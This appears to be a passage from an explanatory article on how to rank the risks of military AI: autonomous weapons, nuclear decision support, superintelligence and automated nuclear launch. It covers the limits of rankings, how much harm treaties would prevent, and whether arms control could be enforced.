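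Militaries already use conventional autonomous weapons and basic forms of nuclear decision support. The order of the other two hazards, superintelligence and automated nuclear launch, is a matter of judgment. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and several companies are trying to build a superintelligence. No government is publicly known to be building an automated launch system.

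The evidence on conventional weapons comes from accident inquiries and combat records. For nuclear autonomy, it comes from experiments on decision support and a few Cold War precedents for automated launch. For superintelligence, it consists of forecasts and theory.

Adding up the ranks would put conventional weapons first and automated launch last, nearly the reverse of the ranking by worst case. The total would be meaningless, because good evidence about a hazard doesn't make it more dangerous. Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between hazards are, a problem they share with risk matrices. The worst case is perhaps a million deaths for the hazard ranked fourth in that column and 5 billion for the one ranked second.

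### Is a ranking still useful?

A ranking by worst case can still help diplomats decide what to forbid outright, which is the use Kallenborn intended. They can agree that nobody should build an automated launch system even if they don't know exactly how much risk it would add.

The ranking is a poorer guide to where governments should focus most of their effort, because that depends on how much harm a measure would prevent. In the earlier example, a treaty that reduced the harm from automated launch by 10% would save an expected 18,000 lives a year, while one that reduced the harm from drones by 5% would save about 27,000.

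It also depends on whether anyone could enforce the measure. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI because its civilian and military uses are often identical. Inspectors would have to look into countries' commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI easy to recognize, for example by using different hardware.

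A ranking can also mislead by drawing attention away from its lower tiers. AI Frontiers argues that researchers and policymakers are so fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see a similar problem in military planning, where governments seem willing to consider almost any autonomous weapon less dangerous than a nuclear one. They add that "human in the loop" increasingly means a person who presses a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. A weapon supervised this way might be ranked low because a person formally approves each attack.

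Treaties that follow the ranking could leave the cause of a top-tier hazard unregulated. A ban on automated launch wouldn't restrict drones that hunt submarines. If those drones became good enough to threaten a country's ability to retaliate, its government would have a new reason to break the ban.
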